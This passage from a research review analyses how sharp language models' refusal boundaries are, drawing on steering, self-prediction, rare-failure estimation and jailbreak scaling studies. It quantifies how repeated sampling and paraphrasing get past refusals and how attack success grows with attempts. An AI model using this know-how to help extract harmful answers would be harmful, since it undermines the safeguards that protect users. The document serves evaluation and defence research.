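The clearest account of how behaviour changes with steering strength comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They treat the model as if it were weighing two hypotheses about how it should behave. One is a target concept, such as a particular persona, and the other is everything else. Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of the target after some text:

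log-odds after the text = log-odds before the text + log(how likely the text is under the target / how likely it is otherwise).

The last term is the evidence in the text. Suppose the prompt contains N earlier questions, all answered as the persona would answer them. An ideal reasoner would gain the same amount of evidence from each example, but language models gain less from later ones. If the nth example contributes A·n^(ρ−1), with ρ between 0 and 1, the total is approximately

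A(1^(ρ−1) + 2^(ρ−1) + … + N^(ρ−1)) ≈ (A/ρ)N^ρ = γN^ρ.

Steering enters through an assumption about the activations, which is that a weighted sum of them gives the log-odds. If v is the list of activations and w the list of weights, the log-odds are w·v plus a constant. Adding m times a direction d changes this to

w·(v + md) + constant = w·v + constant + m(w·d).

The change is m multiplied by the fixed number a = w·d. It doesn't depend on v, so steering shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains. Collecting the terms, with b for the log-odds when there are no examples and no steering, gives

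z = am + b + γN^ρ, and p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The probability p therefore follows an S-curve as steering increases. The model is equally likely to behave either way when z = 0, which happens at

N* = (−(am + b)/γ)^(1/ρ).

In an invented case with b = −5, γ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, it takes 25 examples to reach even odds without steering. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds lowers this to 9.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas, including a psychopathic, a Machiavellian and a narcissistic one. Each question asked whether the model would say a given statement, and they read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly from the network. They varied the steering strength and the number of examples, from 0 to 128, and averaged the results over 100 random prompts for each combination. They then fitted the formula with some steering strengths left out and used it to predict the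 results at those strengths.

| Model | Correlation of predicted and actual probabilities | Correlation for the crossover point N* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The first correlation was also 0.98 for Llama-3.1-70B, which adopted the personas after only a few examples.

Bigelow and colleagues found that the log-odds move in a nearly straight line with steering strength, and that the effects of steering and examples add together. The S-shaped probability curve follows from that straight line, since any probability is a logistic function of its own log-odds. If refusal works the same way, this would help explain why a small rewording reverses some of a model's decisions to refuse or comply but not others. A rewording that adds 3 to the log-odds of complying raises the probability from 18% to 82% if the log-odds start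 at −1.5. If they start at −10, the same rewording raises it from 0.005% to 0.09%, which is too small a change to notice.

However, the fits are for personas rather than refusals, and they describe averages over many prompts. The fitted steepness could also be wrong despite a high correlation, because two S-curves with the same midpoint and somewhat different slopes are highly correlated.

The straight line and the S-curve describe only moderate steering. When Bigelow and colleagues steered too strongly, the probability drifted back towards 50%, even with many examples in the prompt. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar reversal for refusal in two small Qwen3 models. As steering increased, the refusal rate on unsafe requests rose to a peak and then fell almost to zero, probably because the intervention disrupted the model's processing.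 The peak was 90% to 95% in the larger model but only 40% to 77% in the smaller one, depending on the test set. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a related limit in a simplified model, where very strong steering makes the output effectively the same for every prompt.

### From one direction to a sharp verdict

The argument that a refusal direction makes a model refuse or comply almost deterministically has four premises. First, refusal depends on one internal variable. Second, the probability of refusing is a logistic function of that variable. Third, the gain is high, meaning that a small change in the variable changes the log-odds of refusing a lot. Fourth, few prompts lie near the midpoint, where the model is equally likely to refuse or comply.

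A logistic function of a single variable produces an S-curve, but the curve may be gentle. In the invented case with a midpoint of 25 examples, the probability rises from 10% to 90% between about 8 and 52 examples. Increasing the gain by making b and γ both ten times larger would keep the midpoint at 25 but narrow the rise to between about 23 and 27 examples.

A natural scale for refusal sets the average harmless prompt at 0, the average harmful prompt at 1, and the midpoint at 0.5. The gain is then the change in the log-odds of refusal from 0 to 1. The last two columns of the table show how many prompts would have a refusal probability between 10% and 90%. The first is for prompts spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the second is for prompts in two equal clusters around 0 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.15.

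| Gain | Refusal probability at 0 | Refusal probability at 1 | Wavering prompts, even spread | Wavering prompts, two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12% | 88% | 100% | 63% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 44% | 3% |
| 40 | under 0.0001% | over 99.9999% | 11% | 0.1% |

With a gain of 10, a model looks almost deterministic on typical harmful and harmless prompts, but its response still varies between refusal and compliance on nearly half the prompts in an evenly spread set. The tests by Arditi and colleagues moved activations by about the whole gap between the harmful and harmless averages, so a gain of 10 could produce the large changes they saw.

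Having only one refusal direction also adds little support to the argument for sharp verdicts. The log-odds of a verdict are a single number however many features the model uses, and several independent features can make that number vary more across prompts than one can. Suppose five independent directions each contribute a standard deviation of 1 to the log-odds. Their sum has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2, which is above the √2 needed for two peaks in the histogram, while one direction alone falls below it. Finding more refusal directions is therefore not evidence against sharp verdicts.

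There is little evidence for high gain. In the Gemma results, refusal of benign requests rises with steering strength, but these are averages over 100 requests, which can rise gradually even if the model switches abruptly from complying to refusing on each one. The steering strengths also aren't given as a fraction of the gap between harmful and harmless prompts, so they can't be placed on the scale from 0 to 1. Amplification by 1/β in preference training would be one source of high gain if it acts on this part of the network.

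A better measurement would follow each prompt separately. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable method, though for steering in general. It records the difference in score between two possible answers at seven steering strengths, and measures steerability by the slope of a line fitted to the averages. It also counts the inputs that steering pushes the wrong way, which an average would hide. Researchers could get the gain directly by fitting a line to each prompt's log-odds of refusing, provided they also measured the gap between harmful and harmless prompts in the same units.

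Arditi and colleagues provide partial evidence about how many prompts lie near the midpoint. They estimated the log-odds of refusal from the probability that a reply would begin with a typical refusing word, such as the "I" of "I cannot". In Gemma 2B, this measure separated harmful from harmless instructions, but most of the instructions were clear cases, such as writing a computer virus or describing two benefits of college. The researchers also removed harmful prompts that the model leaned towards answering and harmless ones that it leaned towards refusing from their validation and test sets, so those sets can't show how many ordinary requests fall in between.

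Larsen and *Door-in-the-Face Requests* sampled prompts repeatedly, and most prompts drew the same verdict every time. This indirectly supports the two premises taken together, but the consistency could come from high gain or from prompts that lie far from the midpoint. To tell which, researchers would have to measure the strength of the refusal direction on a graded set of requests and sample each request many times.

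## Whether refusals can be predicted

When a model either almost always refuses a prompt or almost always answers it, a user can easily predict whether a prompt that worked yesterday will work today. Such sharp verdicts can make it harder for a developer to predict how the model will treat untried prompts near the boundary between refusing and answering. They also make it very hard for a safety team to estimate how often the model will answer a request it almost always refuses, because ordinary testing turns up no failures.

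### The next reply to a tested prompt

If most compliance probabilities are near 0 or 1, a single reply to a prompt is a good predictor of the next reply to it. Suppose the probabilities across prompts follow a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to a. After one refusal, the chance that the model refuses the same prompt again is (a + 1)/(2a + 1).

| Compliance probabilities across prompts | a | Chance of a second refusal |
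|---|---|---|
| Clustered around 0.5 | 10 | 52% |
| Spread evenly | 1 | 67% |
| Piled up near 0 and 1 | 0.1 | 92% |

Single replies from Larsen's models usually matched the majority label, so the models behaved most like the last row. Such a prediction holds only while the model stays the same. Only GPT-5 mini was a fixed snapshot among the nine commercial models in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. Providers can update the other eight without changing the models' names.

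### The verdict on a new prompt

To predict the verdict on an untried prompt, a forecaster has to judge which side of the boundary the prompt is on. Suppose they place it a quarter of a point on the compliant side of the ten-point scale, but it is really a quarter of a point on the other side. With a gentle boundary (k = 1), they forecast a 56% chance of compliance when the true chance is 44%. With a steep one (k = 10), they forecast 92% when the true chance is 8%. A steeper boundary doesn't necessarily reduce the number of verdicts they predict correctly, because it also makes their correct placements more reliable. But it makes the forecast error from a wrong placement much larger, and the model repeats the unexpected verdict almost every time they ask.

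Rewording a request can make it much harder to predict whether a model will refuse. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) generated 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer to the original wording about once in 8 million replies, but to one paraphrase 28% of the time. The difference is about 15 units of log-odds. This compares the original with the most extreme of the 25 paraphrases, and the smaller estimate is rough, but it shows that a rate measured on one wording does not reliably predict the rate for another.

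*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* asked models to predict their own refusals. Each model saw a request, predicted whether it would refuse, and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a new conversation, without the prediction. Each request came in three wordings. The table gives the share of correct predictions, both overall and grouped by how often the model refused the request across its wordings. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

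| Model | All requests | Calibration error | Refused 0–20% | Refused 20–40% | Refused 60–80% | Refused 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 0.017 | 98.8% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 96.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 0.048 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 0.095 | 96.4% | 66.0% | 69.1% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 0.216 | 68.7% | 55.6% | 66.7% | 98.9% |

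Accuracy fell sharply on requests with mixed verdicts. With three wordings, a mixed request normally has one verdict that differs from the other two, so always guessing the more common verdict would score 67%. GPT-5.2 scored about that, and Llama did no better. The Claude models scored 75% to 79%. Predicting the same verdict for all three wordings could not score that high, so they must sometimes have identified which wording got the different verdict. However, each had only 32 to 38 mixed requests and answered each wording only once, so some of the differing verdicts may have been due to chance and impossible to predict.

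The study also reports, as a sign of sharp transitions, that at most one request per model had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. But with three wordings per request, the only possible rates are 0, 33, 67 and 100%, so a gap around 50% would appear even if the transitions were gradual.

Sonnet 4 predicted its own behavior more accurately on requests the researcher labelled borderline (Level 3) than on "likely harmful" requests (Level 4). Its error rate was 9.0% at Level 3 and 20.7% at Level 4. Models refused only 0.3% of Level 3 requests, compared with 57% at Level 4, so always predicting compliance at Level 3 would have been almost perfect. Nearly all of Sonnet 4's errors at that level were therefore refusals it predicted but didn't make.

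Much of the overall accuracy may require no self-knowledge. A rule that predicts refusal at Levels 4 and 5 and compliance at lower levels would be right about 93% of the time if models answered everything at Levels 1 and 2 and refused everything at Level 5. Sonnet 4's predictions about itself are also right about 93% of the time.

Confidence ratings were useful for only some models. Sonnet 4.5 gave its top confidence rating to 85% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were correct. Llama was right only 76.3% of the time at top confidence, partly because it predicted far too many refusals. GPT-5.2 made 80% of its errors at top confidence, so its ratings were little help in spotting mistakes. GPT-5.2's accuracy also dropped from 88.9% to 56.8% when partial refusals no longer counted as refusals.

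### Whether a model knows more than an outsider

Writing a question that a model will refuse is harder than predicting whether it will refuse an existing one. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* needed questions near Claude Opus 5's refusal boundary, and counted a question as usable if Opus 5 refused it at least once in four tries. When the researcher asked Opus 5 to write questions it would find hard to answer, 9 of 40 were usable (22.5%). GPT-5.6 sol, given examples that Opus 5 had refused and others it had always answered, wrote 28 usable questions out of 40 (70.0%). Given only a written description of the kind of question needed, it wrote 10 usable questions out of 100.

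The study concludes that models predict their own refusals poorly, but Opus 5 had no examples to work from. Examples gave GPT-5.6 sol an advantage that did not last. Its yield fell to 41 of 180 (22.8%), even with examples, when every question had to use a different combination of institution and accusation. A fairer test would give both models the same examples and subjects.

Research on self-prediction in general, rather than on refusals, has reached conflicting conclusions. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' predictions from records of their own past behaviour had a correlation of 0.19 with their measured behaviour, compared with 0.28 for an outside model given the same records. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models to predict their own behaviour and each other's, and found no advantage for self-prediction. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that a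 simple classifier that saw only the input text did as well as the models themselves in the tests it examined.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that a model's explanations of its own answers were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations by models from other families that had given the same answers. This could reflect the model's knowledge of itself, but *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers another explanation for such results, that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves. A record of whether the model actually refused similar prompts currently looks like a better basis for predicting refusals than the model's own opinion.

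### What zero failures can show

A safety team often has a record with no failures in it. The upper 95% limit on the compliance probability p, which was about 3% after a hundred straight refusals, comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of n refusals in a row, equal to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A thousand refusals in a row therefore put the compliance probability below about 0.3%, but give no lower limit. A model with log-odds of −10 would refuse all thousand requests in 96% of such tests, and one with log-odds of −14 would do so in 99.9%. The test can hardly distinguish the two models, although the first complies about 55 times as often.

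The limit also applies only to failures that the judge detects. If the judge misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.

Angell and colleagues show that testing one reply per request can miss many harmful answers. When they took one greedy reply to each of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request at a temperature of 1, it answered 74.0% harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Judge errors could inflate the results from repeated sampling, since a judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000 would mark about 63% of requests as having a harmful answer even if every reply were safe. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge made such errors less often than that, at least on Olmo's replies.

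### Extrapolating from a model that fails more often

Counting ten failures that each occur once in 100,000 replies takes about a million samples. A method from May 2026, called logit path extrapolation, tries to avoid this by using a less safe version of the same model, such as one with its refusal direction removed. At each token, the program mixes the two models' scores:

mixed score = α × original model's score + (1 − α) × less safe model's score.

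The method draws each token from the mixture and gives it to both models before drawing the next. When α is 1, the mixture is the original model. Researchers measure how often the mixture complies at lower values of α, where compliance is common enough to count. They fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extend it to α = 1. For example, if the mixture complied 30% of the time at α = 0.4, 3% at 0.6 and 0.3% at 0.8, the estimate for the original model would be 0.03%.

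The developers tested the method on harmful prompts that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times out of 100. Some of these prompts drew at least one compliant reply in 100,000 tries. The developers claim that the method separates those prompts from the rest as well as direct sampling does, with up to 30 times fewer samples. This claim is only about telling riskier prompts from safer ones, which is easier than estimating each prompt's exact compliance rate.

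The method requires the next-token probabilities of both models, and it assumes that the logarithm of the compliance rate changes linearly with α. This is partly to be expected, because the log-odds between any two candidate tokens after the same text change linearly with α. If a single choice between two tokens determined whether the model complied, the log-odds of compliance would be linear too, and at low probabilities the logarithm of the rate almost equals the log-odds. At high probabilities the curve flattens as the rate approaches 100%, so a line fitted there is too shallow and overestimates the original model's rate.

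Real replies contain many tokens, however, and *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) points out that straight lines for individual tokens don't guarantee a straight line for whole replies. A model may also fail in several ways. Suppose it reveals dangerous instructions as a plain list once in a million replies and as a story ten times in a million. If mixing in the less safe model makes only the lists more common, lists will make up most of the measured failures. Extending the line back to the original model will then give an estimate of about one failure in a million, when the true total is eleven.

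Reichherzer and colleagues propose a refinement that needs labelled replies from only one mixture. For each failing reply, they calculate how quickly its probability changes with α. The average over the failing replies gives the slope of the line:

slope of log P(failure) = average, over failing replies, of the slope of log P(reply).

They tested this on versions of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to write secure code, where a failure was usually an insecure line or function. Their estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts for 37 of 41 targets, some as rare as a few in 100,000. Their method was typically wrong by a factor of 1.35, compared with 2.11 for a line fitted to four mixtures with the same number of labelled replies. Their worst underestimate was about eight times too low, in a case where only 12% of the real failures matched a program among the mixture's failures. None of these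 tests involved refusals, where compliant replies are longer and more varied.

Angell and colleagues instead use importance sampling. They sample from a model steered away from refusal, then weight each harmful reply by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it. This method doesn't assume a straight-line relationship, and it matched direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But it can badly underestimate the overall probability of a harmful reply if the steered model rarely produces the original model's most common failures. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train the substitute model to fail more often without concentrating on a few easy failures. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model and devote more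 computation to partial replies that seem to be heading towards a failure.

### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

A developer may also want to predict the highest probability of a harmful reply among the many prompts that users will send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this probability for each prompt in a small test set, then extrapolate from the ten highest. In their formula, −log Q shrinks as a power of n, where Q is the highest probability expected among n prompts. For example, if Q rises from 0.0045% among 100 prompts to 0.09% among 1,000, −log Q falls from 10 to 7. Among 10,000 prompts, −log Q is multiplied by 0.7 again, to 4.9, so Q is about 0.7%.

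Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 90,000 prompts, and 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller test that sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, they correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

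These forecasts don't identify which prompt will succeed, and they are sensitive to the few high values in the test set. They also assume that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, an assumption that fails when people reword their prompts after a refusal.

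## What sharpness means for repeated attempts

Someone trying to get a harmful answer out of a model needs to succeed only once, and can ask as often as they like. Extra attempts help more when failures are spread across many prompts than when they are concentrated in a few. Suppose two models both answer harmful prompts 1% of the time on average. The first answers every prompt with probability 0.01 on each attempt, while the second always answers 1% of prompts and never answers the rest. After 100 attempts per prompt, the first model has answered 63% of prompts at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and the second only 1%.

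Most real models probably lie in between. The middle column of this table shows a third model with the same average. Its compliance probabilities follow a Beta distribution with a = 0.1 and b = 9.9, so it almost never complies with most prompts but often complies with a few.

| Attempts per prompt | Same chance on every prompt | Beta distribution | Always or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
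| 10 | 10% | 7% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 37% | 1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | 1% |

The same formula produces all three columns. Let P be the probability that a reply to a given prompt is safe. If the attempts are independent, the chance of k safe replies in a row is P^k. Averaging over prompts gives the share that survive all k attempts, so the share with at least one failure is

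success after k attempts = 1 − E[P^k].

For k above 1, P^k curves upwards, so spreading out the values of P while keeping their average fixed raises E[P^k], the average chance that all k attempts fail. For a given average failure rate, repetition therefore helps an attacker most when every prompt has the same chance of failing, and not at all when each prompt either always fails or never fails.

### Slow growth and fast growth

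After many attempts, the only prompts still unanswered are those the model almost never answers, so the growth of the success rate depends on how many prompts have P close to its maximum. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) derives this dependence. If the model answers a prompt with probability q on each attempt, the prompt is still unanswered after k attempts with probability of about e^(−qk), which is small unless q is around 1/k or less. Suppose the share of prompts with q below some small value ε is about cε^ν. The share still unanswered after k attempts then shrinks in proportion to k^(−ν), so the success rate grows polynomially, which can be very slow. If ν is 0.3, making ten times as many attempts only halves the number of unanswered prompts, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 2,000 times as many.

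This assumes that some prompts are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe. An attack might instead lower P on every prompt, so that even the safest has a maximum of p̂ = e^(−μ), with μ above zero. For large k, the general result is

share surviving k attempts ≈ c Γ(ν + 1) k^(−ν) e^(−μk),

where Γ is the gamma function, a constant here. The last factor is exponential and eventually dominates. With ν at 0.3 and p̂ at 0.99, going from 100 attempts to 1,000 halves the number of survivors through the polynomial term and divides it by a further 8,000 or so through the exponential one.

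Halder and colleagues tested instruction-tuned Llama and OLMo models with and without adversarial text added to the prompt. When the text was absent or had little effect, success grew polynomially with the number of attempts. Stronger attacks added the exponential term. Under attack, GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to the polynomial curve, while Llama-3.2-3B clearly deviated from it. Halder and colleagues conclude that whether the exponential term appears depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training. That is plausible, but GPT-Turbo-4.5 and Llama-3.2-3B differ in many other ways.

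### Predicting many attempts from a few

If a prompt has no failures in 100 attempts, putting that measured rate into the formula predicts that it will never fail, even in 1,000 attempts. This prediction can be wrong, because a prompt that fails 0.5% of the time has a 61% chance of no failures in 100 attempts but is almost certain to fail at least once in 1,000.

Feng and colleagues instead fit a Beta distribution to the counts for all the prompts together. The parameter a describes how prompts pile up near zero, and does the same job as ν. If a share S of the prompts survive n attempts, the share that survive a larger number N is about

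S × (n/N)^a.

For example, if 40% survive 100 attempts and a is 0.3, about 20% should survive 1,000. Feng and colleagues write at one point that risk grows quickly when a is small, but under their formula it grows slowly.

Across twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. In half of the combinations, the true figure was above 97%, so a prediction could not be more than 3 points too high. The largest error was about 6 points, and most errors were underestimates.

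Their data also include a real example like the two imaginary models. Going by the fitted parameters, a single attempt on GPT-4.1-mini succeeded about 27% of the time with the attack that has the U-shaped distribution, and about 15% with an attack that makes random surface changes to the prompt. The second attack had overtaken the first by the fifteenth attempt, and after 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the first. If every request had the same 27% chance under the first attack, fifteen attempts would have succeeded on 99% of them. A ranking of attacks or models based on single attempts can therefore reverse when attackers keep trying.

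The strongest challenge to both results comes from *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026), which tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Biroli added random noise to the network's internal representation of each prompt rather than rewording the prompt, which gives an unlimited supply of slightly different inputs. In the two Qwen chat models, the logarithms of the prompts' failure rates were roughly normally distributed. When failures are rare, this is nearly the same as the assumption that log-odds are normally distributed.

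Under that assumption, the exponent keeps rising as attempts accumulate, because the share of extremely safe prompts falls faster than any power of ε. In Biroli's measurements, it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000, without levelling off. Using data from up to 100 variants of each prompt, Biroli predicted the share of prompts that would survive 10,000 variants. For the two Qwen models, the predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 to 2 for the Beta fit. However, Biroli's fit used 300 replies to every variant, far more data than most safety teams collect. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, also found that a single Beta distribution fitted poorly, because success rates in their tests were bimodal across requests.

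Biroli also offers a different explanation for the exponential term. A benchmark has a finite number of prompts, and one of them is the hardest. Once the others have failed, the surviving share depends only on that prompt and decays exponentially, whatever the wider population of prompts. When Biroli took random subsets of the prompts, smaller subsets switched to exponential decay sooner, as this explanation predicts.

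Attacks might still cause exponential growth despite this objection, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. An attack that makes every prompt easier also makes the hardest one easier, so it would bring forward the switch to exponential decay even if the benchmark's size were the only cause. GPT-Turbo-4.5 might have stayed on the polynomial curve because nobody sampled it often enough to exhaust its hardest prompts. Repeating the attacks on increasingly large benchmarks would help settle this. If the exponential term comes from the attack, it should appear at about the same number of attempts on large benchmarks.

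### Repeating a prompt and changing it

So far, an attempt could mean either repeating the same prompt or rewording it, and the difference matters a lot for a sharp model. Suppose every harmful request has thousands of possible wordings, and the model always answers 1% of those wordings and always refuses the rest. Someone who picks one wording at random and repeats it 100 times succeeds on 1% of requests, while someone who picks a new wording at random each time succeeds on 63%. When the wording is fixed, this model behaves like the second model at the start of this section, and when the wording varies, it behaves like the first.

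Consistency therefore protects against repeated attempts only while the input stays the same. Biroli's design separates the effect of repeating an input from the effect of changing it, because it samples many variants of each prompt and many replies to each variant. The following table shows what Biroli's fitted parameters predict for a typical prompt in two of the models.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 2 9B |
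|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, averaged over variants | 8% | 5% |
| Failure rate of the median variant | 0.4% | 5% |
| Failure rate exceeded by the worst tenth of variants | 29% | 7% |
| Chance of a failure, one random variant asked 100 times | 47% | 97% |
| Chance of a failure, 100 variants asked once each | over 99.9% | 99% |

Llama and Gemma have similar average failure rates, but a few variants of the input account for most of Llama's failures, while nearly all variants fail at about the same rate in Gemma. Repeating one input is much less effective against Llama than against Gemma, but changing the input slightly each time removes Llama's advantage. This shows that a model can be highly sensitive to small changes in the input without having a higher average failure rate. It isn't a fair comparison of how safe the two models are, because Biroli set the amount of noise separately for each.

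Ordinary rewording can have the same effect. In tests by Angell and colleagues, one paraphrase raised the chance of a harmful answer from about one in 8 million to 28%, which no realistic number of repetitions of the original prompt would have matched. When the boundary is steep, even a small change to the input can cause such a jump.

A steep boundary is a weakness mainly for requests near it. In Heverin's study, GPT-4o refused all 25 variants of 72% of the prompts, which suggests that most of the requests were too far from the boundary for modest rewording to matter. Repeated attempts with new wordings also aren't independent. If a request is far inside the region that the model refuses, its close paraphrases will be too, and a hundred of them may give an attacker little more information than one. Nobody has yet measured how many dangerous requests are near the boundary.

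Training may widen the differences between prompts. The logarithm of the failure rate had a standard deviation across prompts of 0.32 in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and 1.76 in the chat version. The base model failed about half the time, where a log scale compresses differences, but the standard deviation in log-odds still rises from about 0.6 to 1.8. Biroli argues that a wide spread is useful against persistent attackers because it makes some prompts extremely hard, although it leaves others easy. Whether that is a good trade depends on which prompts are easy, because a model that always revealed its most dangerous knowledge and refused everything else would still have an excellent curve over repeated attempts.

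### Near zero is not zero

If a prompt's log-odds of compliance are −5, the model complies about once in 150 replies. A tester who asks twenty times will usually see only refusals, but someone who asks a hundred times has almost an even chance of getting the model to comply. At −10, the chance of at least one compliant reply is only 0.5% in a hundred attempts but 36% in 10,000. A model that refuses every time in testing may therefore offer little protection against an automated attacker, especially one who has many requests and needs only one to work.

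In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Llama 2 7B refused all 50 harmful requests when asked once. The researchers then sampled 100 replies to each request, with the same wording and an ordinary temperature of 0.8. Half of the requests got at least one harmful answer, according to their strictest automated judge. If every request had the same chance of compliance, a chance of only about 0.7% per reply would produce this result. The sampling settings discarded the least likely tokens at each step, so the failures did not depend on extremely unlikely tokens.

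The number of real failures among these is less certain. Matching against a list of refusal phrases found a success on all 50 requests, a trained classifier found one on 80% of them, and the strict judge found one on 50%. An informal manual review put the figure at about 42%.

Judge errors build up because an attempt counts as successful if the judge flags any one of the replies. Suppose a judge misses a share m of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones. For a prompt with compliance probability p, the measured failure rate per reply is

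p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

If the judge misses half of the failures, reaching the same measured success rate takes about twice as many attempts. False alarms do more damage. When the chance of a real failure on each attempt (p) is much smaller than the judge's false alarm rate (f), nearly everything the judge flags is an error, and more sampling makes the result worse.

In Biroli's results, one judge flagged 4.4% of replies as unsafe, while a stricter one flagged 0.3% of the same replies. In a blind audit of 500 replies, a human agreed with only 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. The first judge therefore wrongly flagged nearly 4% of all replies. If those errors fell evenly across prompts, a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to fail on 98% of prompts within 100 attempts at each. With the stricter judge, the figure would be about 6%.

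False alarms can also mimic the exponential regime. If the judge wrongly flags at least a share f of the replies to every prompt, the measured P cannot exceed 1 − f, even for a prompt the model always refuses. An attack that lowers the best achievable P changes the curve in the same way. For one Qwen model, the exponential decay began at about 100 attempts under the lenient judge. Under the strict judge it had not begun by 10,000, and Biroli's fit put the start at around 20,000. The lower failure rate under the strict judge explains part of that difference, since it makes the hardest prompt harder, but some of the early decay probably came from the lenient judge's false alarms. Biroli's predictions were about as accurate with the stricter labels, so the shape of the curve may be more reliable than its level.

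### Reporting more than one number

An attack's success rate at one number of attempts therefore leaves out most of what a developer needs to know. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends plotting success against the number of attempts for both the attack and the unmodified request, so that readers can separate the effect of the attack from the effect of trying again.

The settings of an attack matter as well as the number of attempts. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two additional measures. The variant sensitivity measure is

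(best success rate − mean success rate) / best success rate,

calculated over all the settings tested. It is 0 if every setting works equally well and close to 1 if the best one is exceptional. Union coverage is the share of prompts on which at least one setting succeeded.

In one experiment they ran 36 settings of an attack on 100 harmful prompts.

| Model | Best setting | Mean of all settings | Variant sensitivity | Union coverage |
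|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 16% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 3% | 0.84 | 43% |

A developer who saw only the results for the most successful setting would think Llama was safe on 83% of these prompts, when 43% of them succeeded under at least one setting. One reason to report the most successful setting is that it represents what a capable attacker can do. Maple and colleagues agree that it is worth reporting, but point out that an attacker can use several settings, and that different ones may succeed on different prompts.

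Their data can't fully establish that last point, because they tried each setting only once per prompt. The 36 settings were also 36 attempts, so coverage would have grown to some extent even if the settings had been identical. The same problem arises with a second attack, which they tested with three templates. With a single round of conversation, the templates succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of prompts for Mistral-7B. Together they covered 48%, close to the 49% expected if each had succeeded on a random set of prompts. Success with one template therefore barely predicts success with another. This might mean that the templates suit different prompts, or that success on any one attempt is mostly luck, since the attack uses another model to write a new prompt each time. Running one template three times would distinguish the two explanations. If its coverage stayed near 20%, the templates would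 be reaching different prompts, and if it rose towards 48%, the gain would come from repetition.

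## What sharpness means for refusing harmless requests

When a model refuses a harmless request by mistake, the user may ask again. Whether that helps depends on how steep the boundary between refusing and complying is. The number of harmless requests the model refuses on the first try depends mainly on where that boundary lies.

In the logistic model, x measures how harmless a request looks, which can differ from how harmless it is. Suppose the harmless requests in a set have an average rating of 7 and the harmful ones an average of 3, both with a standard deviation of 1.5, so the two groups overlap. With a steep boundary (k = 10) at x₀ = 5, the model refuses 9% of the harmless requests and answers 9% of the harmful ones. If the boundary moves to 6, the model answers only 2% of the harmful requests but refuses 25% of the harmless ones. If it moves to 4, the model refuses only 2% of the harmless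 requests but answers 25% of the harmful ones.

Changing k while keeping x₀ at 5 has a different effect.

| | Gentle boundary (k = 1) | Steep boundary (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused on the first try | 19% | 9% |
| Harmless requests refused five times in a row | 2% | 7% |
| Harmful requests answered on the first try | 19% | 9% |
| Harmful requests answered at least once in five tries | 50% | 12% |

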